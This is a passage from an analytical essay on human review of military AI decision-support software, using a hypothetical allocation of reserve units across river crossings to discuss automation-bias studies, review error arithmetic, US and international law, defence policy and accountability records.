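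Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided automation into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) applied a similar idea to supervising several drones. Its prototype control station had separate levels for allocation, route planning, imagery analysis and weapon control, ranging from manual to fully autonomous. At the river, a commander might let software choose the routes but ask it for a few options on where to send the units, because a bad route usually causes only a detour, while a bad allocation can lose the crossing.

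The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) rejected such scales. The board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" and concluded that they didn't help designers. It argued that the levels draw attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together, and that they wrongly imply a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission. The board preferred to divide each function between person and computer according to the phase of the mission and the level of command. This is a good objection to giving a whole system a single number, but a weaker one to the 2005 design, which set a separate level for each task and intended those levels to adapt.

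People also check an aid differently when it gives advice instead of information. *Transparent systems, opaque results* lists this difference among four features that influence how much people depend on an aid. The other three are the aid's reliability, the difficulty of the problem and how well users can see what the aid is doing.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested that step with 142 students. Each student chose between two uncrewed vehicles in 120 missions, half of them with a recommendation. The system's recommendations and calculations were sometimes wrong. With recommendations, the students chose faster and more accurately, but were worse at telling whether the information on the screen was accurate. The researchers suggest that people examine information more closely when they have to work out the answer themselves. A commander who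 reads the recommendation "all four to North" may therefore make better decisions on average but be less likely to notice the duplicated report.

### Accepting bad advice

The most alarming figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

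*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports an experiment that more closely resembles force allocation. In it, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, given the travel time, fuel needed and risk of discovery. A program recommended one vehicle and was wrong a quarter of the time. When the screen showed little explanation, the students accepted 85% to 87% of the good advice and rejected 72% of the bad.

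At those rates, about 82% to 83% of all decisions were correct. The students had scored 82% to 84% in practice missions without the program, so on these figures it hardly improved their choices, though it cut the time for a correct decision from about 14 seconds to 12. Showing how the program had reached its advice raised the total to about 87%, and nearly all of that gain came from students accepting more good advice. They still missed about 27% of the program's errors, even though the display contained the evidence needed to find them.

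Future officers were less likely than members of the public to switch to a wrong AI answer when they could check it themselves, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The study compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age, from nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. In the easier rounds, where people could verify the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice only, the predicted rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as skill and sex.

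The cadets also rightly gave more weight to advisers they were told had been tested more. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told testing was still going on. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the results but say they can't prove it. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, and people who choose a military academy may differ from the public in other ways.

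These results are hard to compare because the radiologists had to interpret a difficult image, while the cadets could match a wing shape to a guide. A commander checking the plan for North must do both kinds of task. Noticing that South has no units is easy once the screen shows it, but judging whether the trucks are real is more like reading a mammogram.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also be too suspicious of software. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

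The largest recent experiment with military personnel found distrust of software. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, used a close copy of a real targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software. The difference was greatest when the strike threatened heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when the information was more detailed. The team found no automation bias.

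This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers always defer to machines. It is weaker evidence that they review well, because the reported comparison is between two sources of advice, not between good and bad advice. Lower approval of the software's advice could be a harmful mistake or sensible caution. Likewise, if more detail leads people to approve more strikes, that is an improvement only when the strikes deserve approval. Participants also know that researchers are watching, so they may take more care than they would at the end of a night shift.

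The West Point study reports "algorithm aversion" in about 44% of trials for cadets and 45% for the public. It counts every trial in which someone did not switch to correct advice, and the trial counts suggest that this includes many people who had already given the correct answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues call the measure a proxy that can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. If the totals also include trials in which people already agreed with wrong advice, the 8.3% and 18.2% understate how often people gave way when the AI contradicted them.

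Distrust also depends on the stakes. In the civilian experiments in *Putting a human in the loop*, 66% of participants chose to delegate a prediction to an algorithm rather than to another person, though they knew the two were equally accurate. When people could adjust the algorithm's recommendation, use of the algorithm rose by another seven percentage points. They also followed the algorithm's recommendations more closely than a human's, although both sets of recommendations were almost always identical.

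In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when people kept some control over it, and when there was international oversight. A tool that recommends where to send reserve units may look non-lethal to such officers, so they might question it less than the Israeli participants questioned a strike, even though its advice helps determine who later comes under fire.

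### The arithmetic of review

Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer catches half of these but also rejects 5% of the good ones. Out of 100 recommendations, five bad ones get through and the reviewer throws out 4.5 good ones. The total is 9.5 wrong decisions, compared with 10 if nobody had reviewed anything. In general:

wrong decisions = w × (1 − c) + (1 − w) × r

In the formula, w is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and r is the share of good ones that the reviewer rejects. The formula assumes that the commander replaces every bad plan the reviewer catches with a good one. At w = 10% and c = 50%, review makes things worse if the reviewer rejects more than 5.6% of good recommendations.

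Students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment caught about 73% of the bad advice and rejected about 9% of the good when they could see the program's reasoning. If a program is wrong 25% of the time, those rates would reduce wrong decisions to 13.5%. If it is wrong 10% of the time, they would increase wrong decisions to 10.8%. With a better program, people would probably reject less advice overall, but also catch a smaller share of the bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If the software's error rate fell from 10% to 4% while the reviewer's catch rate fell from 50% to 10%, bad plans that got through would fall only from 5% to 3.6% of all plans.

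Adding a second reviewer with the same skill and a veto doesn't solve the problem. If the two judge independently, they catch 75% of the bad plans but reject 9.75% of the good ones, and the total error rate rises to 11.3%. The second reviewer can still be worthwhile, because approving a bad plan may leave South empty, while rejecting a good one may only mean falling back on two, one, one. On these figures, the second reviewer is worth having if a bad approval is at least 1.7 times as harmful as a needless rejection.

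The commander's time also limits review. In DASH 2, some tools produced about 300 options per problem. At one minute each, the commander would need five hours to read them, and the trucks at North will have left by then. Reading only the top three takes three minutes, but then the software's ranking has determined most of the decision, and the commander has checked none of the other 297.

### Changing what the commander sees

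The commander can make better use of those minutes by comparing a few contrasting options than many similar ones. The screen could show all four units at North, the two-one-one plan, and a plan that keeps the fourth unit behind Centre. For each, it could show what happens if the attack comes at South. Comparing the plans would help the commander decide how much to risk on North, a choice that is hard to see in a single recommendation. This remedy is supported only by reasoning and still needs to be tested in an experiment. Staffs have long been able to promote the plan they want by setting it beside two that nobody would choose, and a badly designed program could do the same.

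The evidence is mixed on whether stating a program's uncertainty helps. Tatasciore and colleagues told half their students whether the program's confidence was "high" or "somewhat" high, and trained them that these meant 90% and 60%. The labels were accurate but brought no overall benefit. When the stated confidence was 90%, students accepted more of the good advice but rejected only 64% of the bad, compared with 74% when it was 60%.

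An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter had better results with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. High-confidence advice was right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice only 25%. Some pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, which worked well overall but meant they also rejected the quarter that was right. Confidence labels seem to help most when they separate good advice from bad this sharply.

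At the river, the most useful way to state uncertainty might be to give the condition the plan depends on, such as "This plan is best only if the probability of an attack at North is above 80%." The commander then knows what to investigate. A score such as "89% confident" mainly encourages approval, and here it would also be wrong.

### Recording a judgement first

Another remedy is to make the commander write down a plan before seeing the software's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 members of the public, who read testimony and judged whether defendants were guilty. In one of three cases, a supposed AI system contradicted the testimony. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards.

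Most of the advantage disappeared at the next step. When the people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify it, only 43.2% gave the correct answer. At the same step, 34.2% of the other group did, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 people fully accepted the AI's error. Many of the others apparently moved part of the way, to a "medium" probability of guilt that was also incorrect.

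In the two cases where the AI was right, people did worse if they judged before seeing its assessment. Both cases were judged correctly by 35.1% of these people, compared with 63.2% of those who saw the assessment first. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, again found that judgements made before seeing wrong advice were more accurate.

Writing a plan down first therefore doesn't protect the final decision very well, but it does create a record. The *Correlation Neglect* model requires only the person's judgement alone, the AI's judgement alone, the person's judgement with the AI's help, and the truth. A headquarters that recorded the first three could compare them with the truth to see how often its commanders gave up a good plan for a bad one. The truth is harder to establish, because if no attack comes, nobody learns whether South would have held. Exercises are a better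 place to measure this, since the organizers know what the enemy intended.

### Objectors and rehearsals

A commander could also assign one staff officer to argue against every recommendation. If that officer looks at the same screen, the objections will tend to miss whatever it leaves out. The officer would be more useful with a separate source of information and a specific task, such as phoning the units to check their fuel or finding out whether two reports show the same trucks.

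A reviewer who objects to a recommendation should be able to demand a second look but not veto it. With the earlier figures, a first reviewer flags 9.5 recommendations in 100, five of them bad and 4.5 good. If a second reviewer judges 80% of those correctly, 6.9 decisions in 100 are wrong, compared with 11.3 when two reviewers each have a veto. The 6.9 includes five bad recommendations that are approved because the first reviewer didn't flag them.

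Rehearsal can reveal how many those are. CSET recommends examinations for people who use such software in lethal operations, and regular certification of the units that rely on it. An exercise needs to include deliberately bad recommendations, such as one that relies on a duplicated report or sends a unit that has no fuel. Otherwise officers may learn to trust the system, as the radiologists did during the first ten mammograms. The exercise also needs enough of them to produce a reliable score, because an officer who catches 10 out of 20 bad recommendations could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

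### Deciding in advance

When links fail or time is short, the commander may have no chance to ask any questions. The alternative is to settle some answers beforehand. CSET advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which their forces may use the software, and to prepare those forces to change its settings as conditions change. At the river, the commander might agree these limits with the staff in the afternoon:

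- If headquarters loses its link to the units, the software sends no new moves and unit leaders act on the commander's intent.
- If the last clear image of a crossing is more than an hour old, no plan may empty that crossing.
- If there are fewer than ten minutes to decide, the commander chooses only among plans the staff have already checked.
- The leader of the fourth unit may go to any crossing under attack without asking.
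- All these permissions end at dawn.

Advance approval moves the judgement to a time when the commander can think. But an approval given in the afternoon also covers situations that nobody imagined then. If the enemy attacks two crossings at once, the fourth unit's leader has permission to go to either but no guidance on which matters more. An expiry time limits how long gaps like this last, and a rehearsal may find some of them.

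The limits should also cover what happens if the commander doesn't answer. Having units stay put is safer when they already cover every crossing. If all four units are still on the road behind the river, staying put is risky, and it might be better to send one to each crossing if no answer comes.

### What happens to the time saved

Supporters of decision support argue that speed gives commanders more time for the decisions only they can make. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that people would, ideally, leave technical details to the system and concentrate on higher-level choices. *Prediction and Judgment* gives an economic reason for it. As machine learning makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable. If a program works out the allocations in seconds, the commander can spend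 twenty minutes on a question no drone can answer, such as whether losing South really would be three times as bad as losing Centre.

The opposing argument is that headquarters will use the speed to make more decisions. A staff that produces three proposals an hour leaves the commander up to 20 minutes for each. Software that produces 60 leaves one minute, and the commander may then approve each with little thought. Shereshevsky makes a related argument about targeting, which he calls theoretical. A human-led process might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. Armed forces have often held back partly because they couldn't strike everything they lawfully could have, and that restraint weakens as capacity grows. Careful reviewers who approve only lawful strikes would not prevent this.

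CIGI's *AI at War* repeats press findings that Israel's Lavender system marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that officers often approved its output in under 20 seconds, and that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds are probably incorrect. The number of names would be a problem either way. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes. A force that wants the longer review has to assign enough people to do it or settle for fewer names.

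A better test of review than the approval rate is whether reviewers disagree more often when the system is wrong. A high approval rate can mean that reviewers aren't checking, or that the system is usually right. Agudo and colleagues cite a risk assessment system in Catalan prisons whose users disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Those users may be approving ratings without checking them, but the 3.2% covers all ratings, and most of those below high-risk may be sound.

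An organization can also lead its staff to approve recommendations without really checking them, even when no individual is biased. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such a procedure is obeying orders, so training them to be more sceptical would not help much. The commander would have to change the procedure, for example by limiting the number of proposals per hour to what the staff can check.

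### Subordinates' freedom to act

The US Army uses the term "mission command" for letting subordinates use their own initiative within the commander's intent. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, argue that AI can strengthen this approach. Software would organize large amounts of data sent up from the field, and each subordinate would get back only the short guidance needed for the task. They cite research showing that decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse. They offer a framework with supporting examples but don't report a trial of it.

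The article opens with a Ukrainian captain who sees one alert about an armoured column and requests a strike without reading the full reports. This is fast, but someone who receives only an alert can't tell whether two sightings came from the same source. Short guidance therefore needs a link to the images, even if subordinates rarely have time to open it.

Matei and Reed acknowledge that a senior commander who can see every vehicle on a screen may be tempted to direct every vehicle. They also cite a warning by Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke that people may come to trust AI so much that it effectively commands them. Frequent updates could worsen both problems. If the software sends a new route every few minutes, the leader on the road may start following each one without thinking about the purpose of the move.

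Suppose the leader of the first unit to approach North sees through binoculars that the bridging trucks are plywood. Under mission command, that leader should stop and report, because the purpose is to prevent a crossing, not to reach North by a certain time. If headquarters treats the halt as a failure to follow the plan, the next leader who sees decoys may keep driving.

The commander can prevent this by stating the purpose in the order and saying how far a unit may depart from the order without asking. That freedom needs limits, because four leaders who each go where they think best might all choose the same crossing. The staff should also enter the halt as new evidence, so that the program recalculates instead of sending the unit back on its route. The leader's report is the independent check that the second aircraft failed to provide, because it comes from a different viewpoint and doesn't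 rely on the drones' video.

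## Law, military policy and responsibility

When a commander approves a move that a drone program recommended, the law of war applies to the order just as it would if a staff officer had proposed the move. It is less clear whether any rule applies to the program itself, because most rules on military autonomy concern weapons and the program has no weapons.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It aims to reduce unintended engagements, meaning force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. It excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous, so it does not cover the unarmed aircraft over the three crossings. It also excludes any autonomous system that isn't a weapon system.

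The second probably excludes the allocation program, though that depends on what counts as a weapon system. The directive uses the definition in the Pentagon's dictionary, which has long been one or more weapons together with the equipment, services, people and means of delivery they need to be self-sufficient. That definition easily covers the computer that aims a howitzer, but not the program at the river, because the reserve units' guns and tanks work without it. The program also doesn't select targets. The directive defines target selection as identifying a particular target or a specific group of targets for engagement, and the program's recommendation of "two, one, one" identifies only crossings.

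| System | Inside the 2023 directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed aircraft watching North | No | The directive excludes unarmed platforms |
| Program that recommends "two, one, one" | Almost certainly not | It is not part of a weapon and selects no target |
| Program that orders "two, one, one" with no human approval | Almost certainly not | It still selects no target |
| Headquarters software that ranks targets for several weapons | Open to argument | It depends on whether the software and the weapons form one system |
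| Gun whose own software points out trucks to its crew | Yes, as semi-autonomous | The crew selects the target |
| Weapon that selects and attacks trucks itself | Yes, as autonomous | It needs senior approval, with some exceptions |

The directive therefore doesn't cover the allocation program, whether the program only advises the commander or sends all four units to North without the commander's involvement.

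Software that ranks targets is harder to classify. The directive's list of semi-autonomous weapon functions includes pointing out potential targets and prioritizing selected ones, but only when a weapon system performs them. Maven can pass fire orders to artillery once a person approves them. A lawyer could treat Maven and the guns as one semi-autonomous weapon system, or treat Maven as a planning tool connected to the guns.

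If the directive did apply, the developers would have to show that the system works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its data sources would have to be auditable, and the owners would have to watch for changes that require new tests. No published planning trial meets the first requirement. A military could voluntarily adopt these standards for allocation software.

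The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve every attack. It permits many autonomous weapons if three senior officials approve them before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants such waivers limited and notes that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

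On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the 2023 text within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Anyone applying the 2023 text to a new system therefore needs to check whether a later version has replaced it.

The order revived a dispute about what the directive should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that merges sensor data, assigns targets and directs weapons, because this software now makes the decisions that matter. The proposed wording still requires the software to be capable of selecting and engaging targets without an operator, which excludes a recommendation such as "two, one, one". But CSIS also writes that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". On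 that reading, it would cover the allocation program and arguably a program that schedules fuel deliveries. Whoever drafts an update would have to choose between the narrow version, which is easier to apply, and the broad one, which would also cover software that recommends where to send forces.

Others want smaller changes. Just Security argues for updating the definitions rather than overhauling them. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worries about haste and asked the defense secretary how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if a revision shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgement.

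### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that updated the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and reviews weapons under its own rules. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the department buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system.

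Article 36 may cover more than the American directive because it includes the words "means or method". The allocation program could count as a method of warfare, which lawyers understand roughly as how a force fights, because it changes how a force fights. Opponents of including it can argue that it injures nobody and that armies have never submitted maps, radios or staff manuals to such reviews. This objection is the stronger argument for a program that only spreads reserve units over crossings, but it weakens as the software's role gets closer to an attack, for example when it matches bombs to buildings.

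A review might also find very little, because no treaty prohibits advice on where to put troops. A lawyer who asked only whether the program was unlawful in itself would pass it. A more useful review would examine what the program recommends in realistic cases, such as whether it suggests placing units in villages when woods are nearby. It would also have to cover updates, since a howitzer stays much the same for years but a new language model or a new set of weights could change the program's recommendations overnight.

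### When moving a unit raises a legal question

The duty to take precautions applies whether or not anyone reviewed the software. Most of Article 57 of the Protocol concerns attacks, which the treaty defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Driving a reserve unit to North does not meet that definition. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

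Two other duties can apply before anyone fires. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. According to the Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol, these include movements and manoeuvres with a view to combat. Article 58 requires each side, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. Reserve units are military objectives, so this duty can affect where they are placed.

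Suppose two units bound for North could wait in a crowded village five minutes from the crossing, or in woods 15 minutes away. A program that minimizes travel time picks the village. If the drones would give 30 minutes' warning of an attack, the units would arrive in time from either place, and the commander would struggle to justify choosing the village. With only 10 minutes' warning, the woods are too far away, and the village is easier to justify legally. Which site is justified depends on figures the program already uses, but the commander won't see that there is a choice unless the screen shows both sites.

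An allocation can also narrow the lawful choices later. Suppose the program sends aircraft with small guided bombs to North and leaves only unguided rockets within range of South. An hour later, enemy vehicles enter the town behind South. The officer there must choose the least harmful weapon that is feasible, but the aircraft are now 40 minutes away. The officer may wait for them or call off the attack. The earlier allocation can make a more harmful weapon the only practical one, but it never makes an excessive attack lawful. Whoever moved the aircraft probably did not break the rules on attacks, since nobody was planning an attack on the town then. The duty of constant care might apply, but lawyers disagree about what it requires in such a case.

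The law of war contains no general duty to defend every town, so it does not generally forbid a commander to take the last unit away from South. That changes if the commander's force occupies the area, because an occupier must maintain public order and safety as far as possible. It also changes if the force holds prisoners of war there, whom it must move out of danger, or if it is a peacekeeping mission with a mandate to protect civilians. Even without such a duty, Article 58 requires the force to take feasible steps to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of the fighting, which might include warning them or helping them leave.

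A program won't account for any of these duties unless somebody enters them. It can use "no units in the village unless warning time is below 15 minutes" as a constraint, but not "take constant care", so a person has to keep looking for cases the constraints don't cover.

### The January 2026 memorandum and other policies

Current Pentagon policy favours speed. The Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a memorandum of 9 January from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, set up seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A tool like the one at the river would fit that description. The memorandum does not require a person to approve what an agent recommends.

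The memorandum directs the department to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It lists test and evaluation among possible "blockers" and lets a monthly board waive requirements that are not in statute. It also asserts that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". There is a serious argument for this, because a headquarters that takes 19 minutes to plan may lose a crossing to an enemy who takes one minute. But the memorandum gives no evidence on the size of either risk, and planning faster does not correct a program's errors, such as counting the same decoy twice. If each monthly model could change the plans, the headquarters would also have to repeat its safety tests, such as the 59 clean runs for a 5% limit, every month.

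The memorandum also told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days (by 8 July). Suppliers who accept it can't add their own restrictions. The law of war still sets detailed limits on weapons but few on how reserve units are allocated, so the military's own policy becomes the main restraint on allocation. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says the order implies that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

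Two broader American measures also cover decision support. NSPM-11 requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Its paragraph on accountability holds commanders responsible for duties on free speech, surveillance and privacy, but not for the law of war. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Because this requirement is statutory, the January memorandum's board cannot waive it.

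JSP 936, a 2024 directive, contains the British Ministry of Defence's main rules for AI. It requires the ministry's organizations to assess ethical risks and name a senior officer responsible for AI.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration calls for training that helps users understand a system's limits and reduces automation bias. A separate summit series, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held its third meeting in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 endorsed the closing document, which affirms human responsibility and encourages clear chains of command. The United States and China did not endorse it.

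| Document | Whom it binds | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 memorandum | The Pentagon | Yes, as a priority project |
| NSPM-11 | US national security agencies, with no rights that outsiders can enforce | Yes, as part of AI in general |
| JSP 936 | The British Ministry of Defence | Yes, as part of AI in general |
| Political declaration | Nobody legally | Yes |
| REAIM 2026 document | Nobody legally | Yes, as part of military AI |
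| UN decision of November 2026 | The parties agree to negotiate, but accept no rules yet | No, it concerns autonomous weapons |

Internal orders, which a government can rewrite, and voluntary statements cover decision support most clearly. None of these documents gives the villagers at North a way to challenge an allocation.

### The UN talks

On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, calls the outcome a collapse because the instrument may contain no legal obligations. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, treats the same decision as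 an opening. Both descriptions are fair, since governments agreed to draft an instrument but not to make it binding. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce the text.

Most governments wanted a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a group that wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Supporters of a treaty argue that these weapons raise entirely new problems, and many also object on ethical grounds to a machine choosing whom to kill.

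Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from the United States and Russia. Both have long maintained that the existing law of war governs autonomous weapons. American officials have also argued that the United States may have to build them if its competitors do. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so any one of them can block a treaty. According to the Guardian, the convention has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years.

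Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked states for binding rules on autonomous weapons. It wants to ban those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand or predict, as well as those designed to attack people, and to restrict the rest. It argues that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when. The committee hasn't asked for a similar ban on decision-support tools. It wants these tools to help people make the judgements the law requires, without replacing them.

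Even the strictest of these proposals would not cover the program at the river. A treaty could require human control over every choice of target and still permit software to empty South without human approval. Extending the talks to decision support would address that, but would give reluctant governments another reason to object. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because inspectors can examine a missile more easily than a program on a headquarters server.

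### Who is responsible

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use. This position is sound, since a program can't stand trial, but it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among the people involved.

The commander is responsible for the order. International law also holds commanders responsible for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. But a mistake is not automatically a crime. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the devastation of northern Norway. He had expected a Soviet pursuit that never came, and the judges assessed his decision by the facts as they had honestly appeared to him. A commander who relies on software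 sees the facts largely as the screen presents them. If the screen showed two reports of trucks at North without indicating that they came from the same source, the commander has a good defence, though a much weaker one if the commander had already heard that the program counted reports twice.

Staff officers are responsible for their own part in the decision. An officer who enters the weights, removes a plan from the list or forwards a fuel figure they know is false may influence the result more than the commander does. Military discipline can deal with careless work that falls well short of a war crime.

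Developers are further from the decision and harder to hold liable. A company that knew its program counted reports twice and concealed the fault could face claims for fraud or breach of contract. But American courts protect military contractors from many claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. Contracts that allow "any lawful use" also give the supplier less say over how the military uses the product, which strengthens the argument that the military should be blamed for misuse.

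The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when no individual has committed a crime. If a unit breaks the law because of bad data, bad software and a hurried approval, the state may owe compensation. State responsibility therefore suits failures that many people contributed to, though civilians often have no court where they can claim compensation.

Suppose the commander at the river follows the program's advice and sends all four units to North. The enemy crosses at South and murders people in the town. The murderers and their commanders are responsible for the killings. The commander who left South empty made a bad decision but probably committed no crime. If the four units had parked in a school at North when the woods were available, the legal questions would start with the commander and the staff.

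### Records for an investigator

An investigator can't work out who was at fault from the order alone, because "all units to North" looks the same whether the cause was a decoy, a wrong setting or a deliberate gamble. The Pentagon's AI principles, which Directive 3000.09 repeats, call for auditable methods and data sources. The 2023 directive does not require a log of each recommendation. For the river, the log would need at least this:

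| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with their time and origin | Both reports of trucks came from the same decoys |
| Software version and settings | The program treated the reports as independent, and nobody had given South extra weight |
| Options shown, in order, and any removed | The commander never saw "two, one, one" |
| Time taken | The commander approved the plan 18 seconds after it appeared |
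| Reason for the decision | The commander relied on the 83% figure, or on a patrol report that the program lacked |

The log has to include the output, because a language model can give different answers to the same question and running it again may not reproduce what the commander saw. Models also change. If the headquarters received a new one every 30 days, the model in use would be about 18 versions newer by the time an investigation began 18 months later. The military would have to keep the old version and its settings in working order to test whether the fault was in the software or the data.

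Some of these records are easy to misread. A commander who decides in eighteen seconds may not have checked the plan, or the staff may have already argued about it for an hour. A reason written after South has fallen will probably be more careful than the thinking at the time, so the commander should record the reason in one sentence before the order goes out. Even that sentence could become a stock phrase if the commander has to write it 60 times an hour.

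A complete log would help the enemy by showing which crossings the commander considered weak and how the program responds to decoys. The military would have to protect the log and might delay its release, but the staff and the supplier shouldn't be able to alter it. Someone outside the chain of command also needs access, because otherwise a person like Barakat, the farm labourer injured near Barisha, has no way to learn what the commander saw on the screen.
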